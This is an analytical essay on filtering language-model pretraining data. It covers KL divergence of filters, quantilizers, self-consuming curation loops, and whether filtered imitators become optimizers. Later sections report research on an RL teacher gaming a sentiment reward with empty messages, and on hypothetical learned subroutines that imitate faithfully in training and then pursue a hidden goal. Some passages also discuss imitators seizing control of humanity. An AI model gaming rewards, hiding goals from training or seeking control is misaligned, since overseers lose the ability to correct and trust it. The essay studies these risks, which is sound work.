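| English | Pages that a language detector accepts as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three rules and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
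| DCLM-Baseline | The best of these by DCLM's classifier, after deduplication | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of various sizes on all six datasets for up to 100 billion tokens, repeating the data many times. They then measured the average loss on unseen text from C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a language model. These sources don't favour the unfiltered pool, because the first two are filtered and the third is synthetic.

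With little computing power, the unfiltered pool was the worst choice. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well on it as on the filtered versions, and the researchers doubt that it would ever match its results with the four looser filters. But from 330 million parameters upwards, models trained for long enough on the unfiltered pool overtook those trained on any of the five filtered versions. The larger the model, the sooner this happened. The best loss in the experiment, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

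This filter did worse than DCLM-Baseline even when the researchers gave it 100 million tokens instead of 14 million. They tried the larger amount because 14 million tokens is tiny for a model of that size, which made the comparison look unfair.

Next they added two kinds of junk to the pool. One was random letter strings arranged like words, which barely affected large models. The other was additional web pages with the words of each page shuffled. These pages made the smallest model worse, but they improved the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training, even with several times as much shuffled text as normal text. Only the largest amount, eight times the size of the pool, had not yet improved that model when training stopped.

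Mohri and colleagues explain that a model can still learn from a scrambled page which words belong together, since "France" and "Paris" remain on the same page in any order. It also matters that the scrambled pages were new, because the alternative was to train yet again on the same 670 million tokens. The experiment therefore shows that damaged new text can be more useful than intact text the model has already learned well.

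They suggest that a large model has enough capacity to process good and bad text separately, while a small one has to use the same internal components for both. They prove this for a very simple linear model. If the inputs of different tasks don't overlap, a model with enough capacity learns every task as well as if it had trained on that task alone, and a model with too little capacity has to sacrifice some. The idea that real language models separate good and bad text in this way fits the results, but it is a guess.

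This protection depends on the model recognizing bad text. It doesn't extend to false statements in ordinary prose, because a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that. To see how common such statements might be, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. Pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. In astronomy, for example, there were on average 2.03 supporting and 0.14 contradicting pages per question.

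A second theoretical result in the paper is that filtering improves a model's answer to a factual question only if it keeps a larger share of the correct pages than of the wrong ones. If 90% of the pages on a question are correct, a filter that keeps 10% of the correct pages and 5% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 95%. A stricter filter that selects for something other than accuracy might keep 1% of the correct pages and 2% of the wrong ones, which would lower the correct share to 82%. The second case is plausible, because the school newspaper study found no significant difference in score between reliable and unreliable news sources.

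The full pool behind DCLM holds 240 trillion tokens, about 360,000 times as many as the sample. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between the pool and RefinedWeb with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to seven billion parameters, to estimate how much computing power would make filtering pointless at the full pool's scale. With larger samples, the pool needed more passes to overtake RefinedWeb. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the pool needed about one pass over the smallest sample to beat one trained on RefinedWeb, three passes over two billion tokens, and ten passes over 10 billion.

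Two extrapolations put the crossing point for the full pool near 10³⁰ FLOPs. The researchers estimate that this is about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest training runs, and they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs for 2030. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so using 10³⁰ FLOPs for four passes over the full pool would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

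The two extrapolations agree closely, but both start from the same measurements and extend them to 24,000 times as much text. The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, the looser of the two standard filters. The paper supports looser filtering for larger runs until computing power reaches such levels, and its authors expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the bottleneck.

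They also name other limits. A small sample contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and text from before 2023 contains little AI-written material. All their models use every parameter to process every token, whereas many current models use only some of their parameters at a time and may train less stably on bad data. They didn't try changing the mix of data during training or training the models further afterwards.

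### What the loss leaves out

The case for using no filter rests mainly on loss. Mohri and colleagues chose loss because it is less noisy than benchmark scores and usually improves along with them. Their three benchmarks showed roughly the same trends, with much more noise. But in Ankner and colleagues' experiments, the data selections that gave the best benchmark scores produced models that were worse at predicting unseen text, so loss and benchmark scores can rank datasets differently.

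Loss is also a poor measure of what a model writes when it has no good text to continue. On a page from FineWeb-Edu, the first sentence or two can identify the page as educational, and the model's later predictions can then exclude what it learned from shop pages and spam. A few careless words from a user provide much weaker guidance.

When the training data contained twice as much scrambled text as normal text, the 330-million-parameter model's average loss on normal pages went down. But its advantage disappeared on the first token of a page, where the model can't yet know whether the page is scrambled. A model that imitated this dataset faithfully would produce scrambled text about two-thirds of the time when generating without a prompt, yet this would barely affect its average loss.

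Rare behaviour is even harder to see in an average. Suppose two models are identical except that one begins its reply with an insult in one of every thousand conversations. On polite text, that model's loss is higher by −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, at the first token and the same at every other token. Averaged over a reply of a hundred tokens, the difference is 0.00001. Developers would never notice it in the loss, but with a million conversations a day, the model would insult a thousand people daily.

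Later training might remove such habits, and it might do so equally well whether or not the pretraining data was filtered. Mohri and colleagues didn't test this, because their experiments stop at pretraining. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same instruction tuning to models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data, then compare how the models treat users, including those who write carelessly or try to provoke them.

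## How much optimization a filter applies

Quality filtering and reinforcement learning both shift probability towards high-scoring text, and KL divergence measures the size of the shift in either case. A filter makes every surviving document 1/k times as common as it was in the pool, so

KL(filtered data from pool) = ln(1/k)

Keeping 10% of the pool moves the distribution by 2.3 nats, keeping 1% moves it by 4.6, and keeping 0.1% moves it by 6.9.

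The formula assumes that the text alone determines whether a document is kept. A random 1% sample doesn't move the distribution, because every text has the same chance of being kept. For a given retained fraction k, ln(1/k) is the most that a filter can move the distribution, and GPT-3's random threshold moves it by less than that but more than a random sample would. The divergence also doesn't depend on what the score measures. Keeping only pages whose character count is a multiple of 100 would move the distribution by about 4.6 nats without making the data better or worse.

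These figures are in nats per document. A model with a perplexity of 13 has a total loss of about 2,600 nats on a thousand-token page, so 4.6 nats is tiny by comparison. But it is enough to turn a pool in which one page in a hundred is an encyclopedia article into a dataset of only encyclopedia articles.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scorer picks the best, applies a similar amount of selection. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For that answer to win, the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection makes it n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as common. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

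KL(best-of-n from model) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, that is 4.6 − 0.99, or 3.6 nats. The divergence is smaller than for a filter that keeps 1% because best-of-100 is slightly less strict. About 37% of the time, none of the hundred answers is in the model's top 1%, so the selected answer is a lower-scoring one.

### Reward maximization with a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out the general result behind Wettig and colleagues' sampling rule. For a starting distribution p₀, a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, the best distribution is

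p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof.)

A hard filter is a limiting case of this formula. Let p₀ be the pool, and give each document a reward of 0 if it passes the filter and −1 if it fails. The factor exp(r/β) is then 1 for a pass and exp(−1/β) for a fail. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the failing documents goes to zero while the passing ones keep their relative frequencies, which gives exactly the filtered distribution.

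Korbak and colleagues use this pass-or-fail form for a chatbot that must never curse. They point out that developers can sample from the target distribution without reinforcement learning, by discarding each unacceptable output and generating another. Filtering data and optimizing a pass-or-fail reward therefore target the same distribution, though they may approximate it differently.

Shrinking β is much worse with a graded reward, because it eventually puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They argue that the KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, with p₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update on that evidence. In these terms, a hard filter updates the pool on the fact that a document passed and treats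 that fact as certain.

The table compares the methods for scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Selection | Divergence (nats) | Average score | Greatest possible increase in any text's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 100 times |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| Weighting by exp(score/0.375) | 3.6 | 2.67 | No limit |

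Exponential weighting reaches the same average score as keeping the top 1%, with about one nat less divergence. No other method could reach that average with a smaller divergence. But exponential weighting relies more on extreme texts, where a proxy for quality may fail. It makes a text four standard deviations above the mean about 1,200 times as common, and one at five standard deviations about 18,000 times as common. The 1% filter makes both 100 times as common.

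### A limit on how common any kind of text can become

Suppose some kind of document makes up a share a of the pool. At most, every one of these documents survives the filter, so

share after filtering ≤ a/k

The bound holds however badly the score measures quality. If a pool of a million documents contains 100 that are false but so well written that the filter scores them near the top, they are 1 in 10,000 of the pool. A filter that keeps 1% leaves 10,000 documents, so even if all 100 survive, they are 1 in 100 of the training data. For them to make up half of the data, the developer would have to keep only 200 documents.

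A limit on KL divergence alone would protect much less. A distribution with a divergence of 3.9 nats, less than that of the 1% filter, can raise the share of falsehoods from 1 in 10,000 to one half.

The bound is only an upper limit, since a filter can remove a kind of text entirely. It also applies to document counts, whereas a model trains on tokens. If the falsehoods are longer than the average page, the developer should calculate both their share and the retained fraction in tokens.

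Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same idea to design safer AI agents. Her quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those people are likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, reports that choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times. This follows from the bound, because no harmful action becomes more than ten or a hundred times as likely. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

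A quality filter is a quantilizer over documents, so its guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption that the base distribution isn't too harmful by arguing that people who write down a goal may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Developers of web datasets do write rules against the most common kinds of junk. But a hundredfold increase in something rare is tolerable only if each case does limited harm.

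Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The same problem can arise with a chatbot trained on filtered answers. If the filter keeps 10% of answers and the model imitates the result perfectly, any single answer becomes at most ten times as likely. In a conversation with five answers, a particular sequence of them could become 100,000 times as likely.

### Stricter pipelines and rewritten text

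When developers apply filters in series, the retained fractions multiply and the divergences add. In Mohri and colleagues' measurements of DCLM-Baseline, keeping only English text adds 1.3 nats, the other simple rules add 0.8, and deduplication and the quality classifier together add 1.8. The total is 3.9 nats, so a kind of text can become up to 48 times as common as in the raw crawl. Fang and colleagues then kept less than 4% of that dataset. Together, the two stages keep 0.08% of the crawl, or 7.2 nats, so a kind of text can become up to about 1,300 times as common. A falsehood that makes up 0.01% of the crawl could then reach 13% of the data.

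Much of this selection is harmless, such as removing duplicates or German pages from an English model's training data. But a developer who considers only the last filter will underestimate how common a bad kind of page could have become.

Repeating favoured documents has a similar effect. If a document appears w times in the training data, its frequency rises by a factor of w divided by the average number of copies per document in the pool. Suppose a developer includes the best 1% of documents seven times, the maximum used for Olmo 3, and the rest of the top 10% once. The average is then 0.16 copies, so the repeated documents become about 44 times as common (7/0.16), compared with ten times as common without repetition.

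Machine rewriting, as in Nemotron-CC, removes the bound because the rewritten text was not in the original pool. If a rewriting model confidently adds a made-up claim to one page in fifty, such pages make up 2% of its output, however rare they were on the web. A developer could still bound the effect of filtering this output, but only relative to what the rewriting model produces.

The bound can also be much weaker within a single subject. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 pages about a herbal remedy is a polished falsehood and most of the others are casual forum posts. A filter that keeps 1% of the whole pool might keep only 0.1% of the pages about the remedy, and all of those could be false. They would still be a tiny part of the dataset, but their share of the pages about the remedy is what matters to someone who asks the model about it.

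### When a model stands in for people

A trained model can also produce text that doesn't occur in the data, because the next-token loss hardly penalizes it for spreading a small probability over such text. The 1/k bound applies to the data, so it doesn't cover this text.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can matter once developers optimize the model further. Suppose that trusted people never take a certain harmful action, and a model that imitates them gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches them. The KL divergence of the people from the model is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. An optimized policy that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take. A KL penalty that keeps a policy close to the model therefore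 doesn't necessarily keep it close to the people.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of people's behaviour, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. One explanation is that people will behave as before until some event that has never happened, and will then maximize the reward. Until that event, it makes the same predictions as the explanation without the extra clause, so no amount of data can lower its weight relative to the simpler one. The imitator gives it less weight only because its program is longer. If the clause adds 30 bits to the program, the explanation keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the simpler one's weight. A policy that starts maximizing reward after the event then diverges from the imitator by at most about 30 bits (21 nats) over its whole lifetime.

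More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases extremely slowly.

In another experiment, one copy of Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The teacher had a fixed budget of KL divergence from the original Mixtral for a transcript of 256 tokens, instead of a penalty.

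With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier rated each one neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which the original model also predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's transcripts better than the trained teacher's in 89% of comparisons at 20 nats and 85% at 10.

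A budget of 10 nats can make an event certain if its original probability was about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent throughout such a conversation. They conclude that the silence came from the imitator's uncertainty about people rather than from the people themselves.

The evidence is limited to one task and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to get much reward. They also acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure in their theorem, and that no real model is an ideal imitator. But the distinction between people and their imitators does not depend on the theorem, and the experiment shows that it can matter in practice.

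Filtering human writing avoids this particular problem because the bound is relative to what people wrote, but the problem remains when filtering a model's answers. Alpaca's pool came from text-davinci-003, so the AlpaGasus filter could make an answer at most about 5.5 times as common as in that model's output, but we can't infer from this how often people would give that answer. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that assigns an action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it, and asks for help when those probabilities leave too much undecided. This would restore the guarantee in theory, but nobody knows how to build a practical version.

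### Repeated curation

Later crawls also contain text that models trained on filtered data wrote and people chose to post. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse repeated training on such material in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The JourneyDB dataset contains only pictures that users chose to enlarge.

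In their model, a person chooses one of K candidates with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward, and the next model learns the distribution of the chosen items perfectly. Each round multiplies an item's probability by less than K. With four candidates, polished falsehoods that start at 1 in 10,000 would stay below 4 in 10,000 after one round and below 16 in 10,000 after two. After seven rounds, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits how common they could be.

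When K is large, each round multiplies an item's probability by exp(r(x)), up to a constant. After t rounds the factor is exp(t · r(x)), the same as in KL-penalized reward maximization with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of mild selection therefore have the same result as one optimization with a tenth of the penalty. If the rounds continue, the model ends up producing only items with the highest reward.

A quality filter behaves this way only if it keeps selecting. Applying a fixed threshold to the same documents a second time removes nothing. But if each new crawl consists of the previous model's output, a developer who keeps the top 10% of each crawl moves the distribution by up to 2.3 nats every time.

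Mixing in original data can stop the drift. Let s be the share of curated synthetic items in each round's training data, and let the rest come from the original distribution. If sK is less than 1, then no item ever becomes more than

(1 − s) / (1 − sK)

times as common as in the original, even after infinitely many rounds. With four candidates and one-sixth synthetic data, the limit is 2.5 times, or 0.9 nats, which matches the KL bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove. At one-quarter synthetic data the guarantee is gone. By the same algebra, if a filter keeps the top 1% of the synthetic text, that text must stay below 1% of the training data for the guarantee to hold.

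Developers may have trouble checking this condition. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that studies of model collapse, the degradation of models trained on model output, offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory by repeatedly retraining an image generator on its own selected output. One experiment rewarded images according to an image classifier's confidence in its top answer, regardless of which object it identified. The generator still produced some kinds of object more and more often, because the classifier was more confident about them. When selected images made up a third of the training data and real images the rest, the proportions of each kind of object stayed roughly equal. A quality score that favours certain subjects could cause similar drift in text, although these small image models don't show how fast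 it would happen on the web.

Real data may not be enough if some of the people choosing are hostile. In similar image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from malicious selection.

Developers and the public both select data on the web. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who chooses what a model learns from and a public that chooses which of the model's outputs to share. If some items are favourites of both, only those survive in the long run. If there are no shared favourites, the paper concludes that the developer decides what survives and the public only chooses among those items. That conclusion seems to depend on how the public's choices feed back into training. If each selector multiplies an item's probability by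 exp(r) in every round, where r is the reward that selector gives the item, the order of selection makes no difference and the items with the highest combined reward survive.

Selection doesn't always collapse onto a single kind of item, even without real data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) switch at random between two rewards in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. If the rewards favour clearly different items, both kinds survive in roughly the proportions in which the rewards are used. Using several quality scores might preserve variety in the same way, but writing that none of them favours would still disappear.

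Most of this theory assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. When the model trains only on curated synthetic data, any item can take over if it starts with a large enough share and people's tastes already lean towards it. When each round includes enough data from a fixed reference distribution, the model and its users settle into the same state wherever they start. That state depends on the reference data, so whoever chooses that data influences what people come to prefer.

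## Whether filtering turns an imitator into an optimizer

A quality filter shifts training data towards high scores, much as a mild optimizer would shift a model's output. Some alignment researchers have recommended imitation because it avoids optimizing a score. If filtering reintroduces the score through the data, a model trained on filtered text may lose some of the benefits these researchers claim for imitation.

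### The case for imitation

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines the simplest kind of imitator, a "copycat" AI system that predicts what its user would do and does the same. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do," so it won't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. An optimizer lacks this safeguard, because the plan that scores highest on an imperfect measure may be one that no person would consider.

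Another of his essays, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, describes a training game in which a person and an AI system both perform a task and an evaluator tries to tell their outputs apart. The AI system learns only to imitate the person, so its training never rewards it for any result in the world. All the optimization is in the person's decisions about how to do the task.

Imitation would avoid Goodhart's law because a proxy diverges from its target only when something selects for the proxy. People do select for proxies, for instance when they write to please an examiner. An imitator will copy that too, but it won't select for the proxy more strongly than people do. The argument would also apply widely, since much of machine learning is imitation even when it isn't called that, as Christiano points out in *How common is imitation?* (2016). Translation systems, for example, copy human translators.

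*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a version of the claim. Its imitator considers many models of the person it copies, called the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives that action, and the rest of the time it asks the demonstrator to choose. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 30% and 70%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator chooses A 30% of the time, chooses B 50% of the time, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. The paper proves that the questions become rare, and that if an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts, its probability stays below a known bound when the imitator acts.

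The proof assumes that the imitator's set of models includes the true demonstrator. In a simulated travel agency where this assumption held, the imitator started with about half a million models. It asked for help with about 490 of roughly 12,300 client requests, and no client left the agency in any of the 20 runs.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply similar reasoning to the risk of human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

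Each of these arguments depends on the training data showing what people do.

### The challenge from filtering

The argument that filtering undermines imitation has four steps:

1. A model trained on text approaches the distribution of that text.
2. A quality filter shifts the distribution towards high scores.
3. The score is a proxy for what the developers want.
4. So the model optimizes the proxy.

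Christiano gives a reason to doubt that imitators match what they imitate. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to knock them over every time. One such measure is the KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's. If the robot always knocks the blocks over, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks them slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. Christiano considers this a fundamental problem with such imitators.

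Next-token training reduces the divergence in the other direction, of the training text from the model. It penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to text that people write, but only slightly for giving some probability to text that they don't. A language model too small to learn its data fully will therefore tend to spread some probability over text that nobody would write. This objection applies to both sides of the debate, because to the extent that models fail to match their training text, they imitate neither people nor filtered text. But they match common kinds of text well enough for a filter's effects to be visible, as the perplexities of models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu showed.

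A critic can accept that filters shift the distribution of documents and still doubt that this matters much to users, who supply the beginning of the text themselves. Let a be the text so far and b a possible continuation. By Bayes' rule,

p_filtered(b | a) = p_pool(b | a) · P(keep | a, b) / P(keep | a)

Here P(keep | a) is the chance that a document beginning with the text a passes the filter. Suppose that after "My grandmother's soup", 80% of documents in the pool continue in a chatty style and 20% in a formal one, and that the filter keeps 2% of the chatty documents and 10% of the formal ones. Filtering then raises the share of formal continuations from 20% to 56%. But if a is the first half of a court judgment, nearly every plausible continuation may have the same chance of passing, so the filter changes very little. How much the filter shifts the continuations therefore depends on the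 prompt as well as on the fraction of documents it keeps.

The score is sometimes a good proxy. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored Python code by counting violations of PEP8, the language's style guide. If a developer wants code that follows PEP8, this count is very close to the target, whereas educational value and good writing are much harder to count.

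Even a poor proxy may do little damage in a filter, since the filter can only choose among texts that somebody posted. An optimizer that searches freely has more ways to go wrong. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a proxy reward closely matched a "real" reward on a model's ordinary output. As the researchers optimized for the proxy, the real reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve. A filter could have a similar problem if the pool already contains text that exploits its weaknesses, and some web pages are made mainly to score well in automated rankings.

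The most serious objection is to the conclusion, because "optimizes" can mean several things and the premises don't support all of them.

### Three meanings of "optimizer"

A model might count as an optimizer of a quality score in any of these senses:

- It is high-scoring if its outputs score higher on average than ordinary human text.
- It is score-selected if the process that produced it selected for the score.
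- It is score-seeking if the model itself represents the score and chooses its outputs in order to raise it.

Suppose someone uses judges' marks to pick out prize-winning essays, and a student learns to write from them. The student's own essays may also do well with the judges, even if the student doesn't know that the prize exists.

Filtering turns an imitator into an optimizer almost by definition if "optimizer" means a model that produces higher-scoring outputs. If a filter raises the average score of the training data and the model matches that data, its outputs will score higher too.

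Filtering also makes a model an optimizer in the score-selected sense, but more weakly than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, a scorer rates the model's own outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well, which may include tricks that appear nowhere in human text. Filtering ends before training starts, so the model's outputs can't affect which documents it learns from unless developers later collect and filter those outputs.

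The premises don't show that filtering turns an imitator into an optimizer in the sense of a model that seeks high scores. Suppose a classifier gives its highest score to the word "photosynthesis" repeated fifty times, and nobody in the pool has written such a page. A model that maximized the score would output that page, but a model that imitates the filtered text would not, because the text contains nothing like it.

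The spread of scores in filtered data is further evidence that training on it does not produce a model that simply maximizes the score. If scores follow a normal distribution and a filter keeps the top 1%, half the survivors lie between 2.33 and 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest-scoring of a million documents lies nearly five above it. A model that always wrote the highest-scoring text possible would give very low probabilities to almost all of its training data, so its loss would be high and training would correct it.

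A score-seeker that aims only to pass the filter, and otherwise writes like the people in the pool, is harder to rule out. Its predictions would follow the formula above exactly, so researchers could not use the loss on filtered text to tell it from a model with no aim. They would have to examine the model's internal workings or test it in situations unlike its training data.

### Arguments that imitators acquire goals

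Some researchers worry that any strong imitator might develop its own goals, whether or not its data was filtered. David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that people's decisions come partly from planning, so a system that imitates them well should learn to approximate planning. It may not learn to plan as humans do. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument, achieving a goal optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would, so the imitator might learn that instead.

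Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data. Most human behaviour is not optimal, and a theory in which people plan perfectly in a few special contexts but otherwise act like ordinary humans is more complicated than one without those exceptions. In discussion with Cohen, Krueger replied that a neural network might learn planning in general first and the limits of human planning only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

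Cohen and Hutter also doubt that anyone could build a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognize them. A quality filter weakens this part of their reply because it scores every document, so a developer could use it to build a dataset in which every document is close to the highest score available. That would take a far stricter cut than 1%, or many rounds of selection. With the usual cuts, the spread of scores is still evidence against the hypothesis that a maximizer produced the data.

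Hubinger and colleagues (2019) made another argument, about learned optimizers in general. Applied to imitation, the argument is that part of the network could have its own goal, predict human behaviour faithfully during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue the goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would do nothing useful during training except approve a prediction made by another part. A component that always approved would do equally well, so further training should gradually remove the goal. They admit that their answer isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

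Filtering adds little to that dispute, because the filter's score is not part of the loss and training therefore gives no advantage to a subroutine that pursues it. The arguments are also about extinction, which is much more severe than ordinary Goodhart failures. An imitator could be safe in Cohen and Hutter's sense and still write nonsense in a confident, encyclopedic tone.

### Three hard cases

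A model trained only on Wikipedia would score very well with a classifier that uses Wikipedia as its reference corpus, even though nobody needs a classifier to assemble its training data. Any dataset can be made the top-scoring fraction of all text by inventing a score afterward that equals 1 for everything in the dataset and 0 for everything else. Scoring high on some measure therefore can't be enough to make a model an optimizer in an interesting sense.

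Who or what chose the text matters more. Wikipedia's editors can read an article and argue about it, but a classifier trained on Wikipedia applies whatever it learned to billions of pages that nobody has checked. An accidental feature such as length can then decide whether a page is kept. A language model trained on Wikipedia itself imitates the habits of a narrow group of writers, but it does not inherit a classifier's mistakes.

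Suppose ten people answer each question and only the answer that a reward model scores highest goes into the training data. A person wrote every answer, so Christiano's assurance still holds for each one, but the selected answers as a whole don't match how any single person answers. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's terms, the demonstrator is now the procedure of asking ten people and keeping the highest-scoring answer, and their guarantee would hold relative to that procedure. If one person in a thousand writes a flattering falsehood and the reward model always scores it highest, about one selected answer in a hundred will be a flattering falsehood. The resulting model is only mildly score-selected, because every selected answer still came from one of the ten people.

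If a language model writes the ten candidates instead, they may include answers that no person would give, and the reward model may score those answers highly. One round of selection still multiplies their frequency by ten at most. The effect is larger when developers train on the selected answers, have the new model write more candidates, and select again, because high-scoring answers can then become more common in every round.

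According to Wei and colleagues, Ferbach and colleagues found that curation in such loops implicitly optimizes a fixed preference signal. In the image experiments of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, a generator retrained on its own selected pictures produced more and more airplanes, which the selection favoured most, even when nobody selected maliciously. Each round only trained the generator to imitate the selected pictures, but repeating the rounds optimized the preference. A model at the end of such a loop can fairly be called an optimizer in the score-selected sense, but the term fits a model trained on a single selection of human writing much less well.

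### Selection by editors, publishers and readers

Defenders of filtering can reply that no unfiltered human text exists. Editors reject manuscripts, publishers drop authors whose books don't sell, and forum users vote comments out of sight. Writers also revise their own work before anyone else sees it. If selection by a proxy turns imitators into optimizers, then a model trained on library books would be an optimizer of sales and editorial taste even if its developers filtered nothing.

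The reply is right that published text is not a neutral baseline, but the number of different scores used for selection also matters. Suppose a hundred magazines of equal size choose from the same submissions, and each publishes its favourite 1%. One editor loves a mannerism that the others don't care about. It can become a hundred times as common in that editor's magazine, but only about twice as common across all the magazines (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99). If that editor chose for all hundred, it could become a hundred times as common in all of them. A quality filter is in the position of that single editor, and several developers have reused the same classifier recipe.

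This counterargument is weaker when editors share a taste. Most publishers prefer standard English, so having many editors doesn't cancel out that preference. Some selection outside AI also uses a single score. A search engine ranks much of the web with one system, and a large forum counts everyone's votes by the same rule.

Human selectors can also adapt, while a fixed filter can't. An editor who notices that contributors have learned to imitate her favourite style can start rejecting them. The evaluator in Christiano's game also keeps learning as the AI system gets better at passing for the person. A quality classifier normally stops learning before it scores the pool, so a page that exploits one of its mistakes will pass every time. Human selection and filtering therefore differ in degree, but the difference can be large for errors peculiar to a single classifier.

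### Labelling text instead of removing it

Developers can also use a quality score without discarding anything. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this in an early comparison of ways to build human preferences into pretraining. In their method, conditional training, a scorer rates each sentence or line of code, and a special marker in front of it labels it good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds, and users then begin the model's input with the "good" marker.

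They compared this with ordinary training, with filtering, and with three methods that change the loss. Every model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The tasks were to avoid toxic language, avoid revealing personal information, and write Python that follows PEP8. For filtering, they discarded documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal, so some of filtering's disadvantage may come from repetition.

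A classifier gave text from the ordinary model an average toxicity score of 0.0141 and text from the conditional model 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted content on every task. On the personal information and PEP8 tasks, however, filtering moved the model's general output further from a much larger OpenAI model's output than any other method did, which the researchers treat as a sign of lost ability. Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering did better than conditional training on a test of writing working code.

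Labelling throughout pretraining also worked better than adding labels late. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The researchers note that Google later reduced toxicity by labelling only a fraction of its pretraining data.

These high scores don't show that the models became better, because the researchers measured success with the same scorers that had labelled the training data. For example, if the toxicity classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse, a model that avoids the dialect will get a better score. The models also remained open to attack. Their answers kept getting worse over ten rounds in which another language model searched for prompts that would draw out bad behaviour.

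Labelling doesn't remove the proxy problem in principle either. If the labels apply to whole documents and use the filter's threshold, then

p(x | good) = p_pool(x) · P(good | x) / P(good)

If P(good | x) is 1 for documents that pass and 0 for the rest, this is exactly the filtered distribution. A model that learned it perfectly would write the same text after the "good" marker as a model trained on filtered data. Labelling has the advantage that the model also learns from the low-scoring text, so it can handle such text when a user supplies it, and developers can stop using the marker if the score turns out to be misleading.

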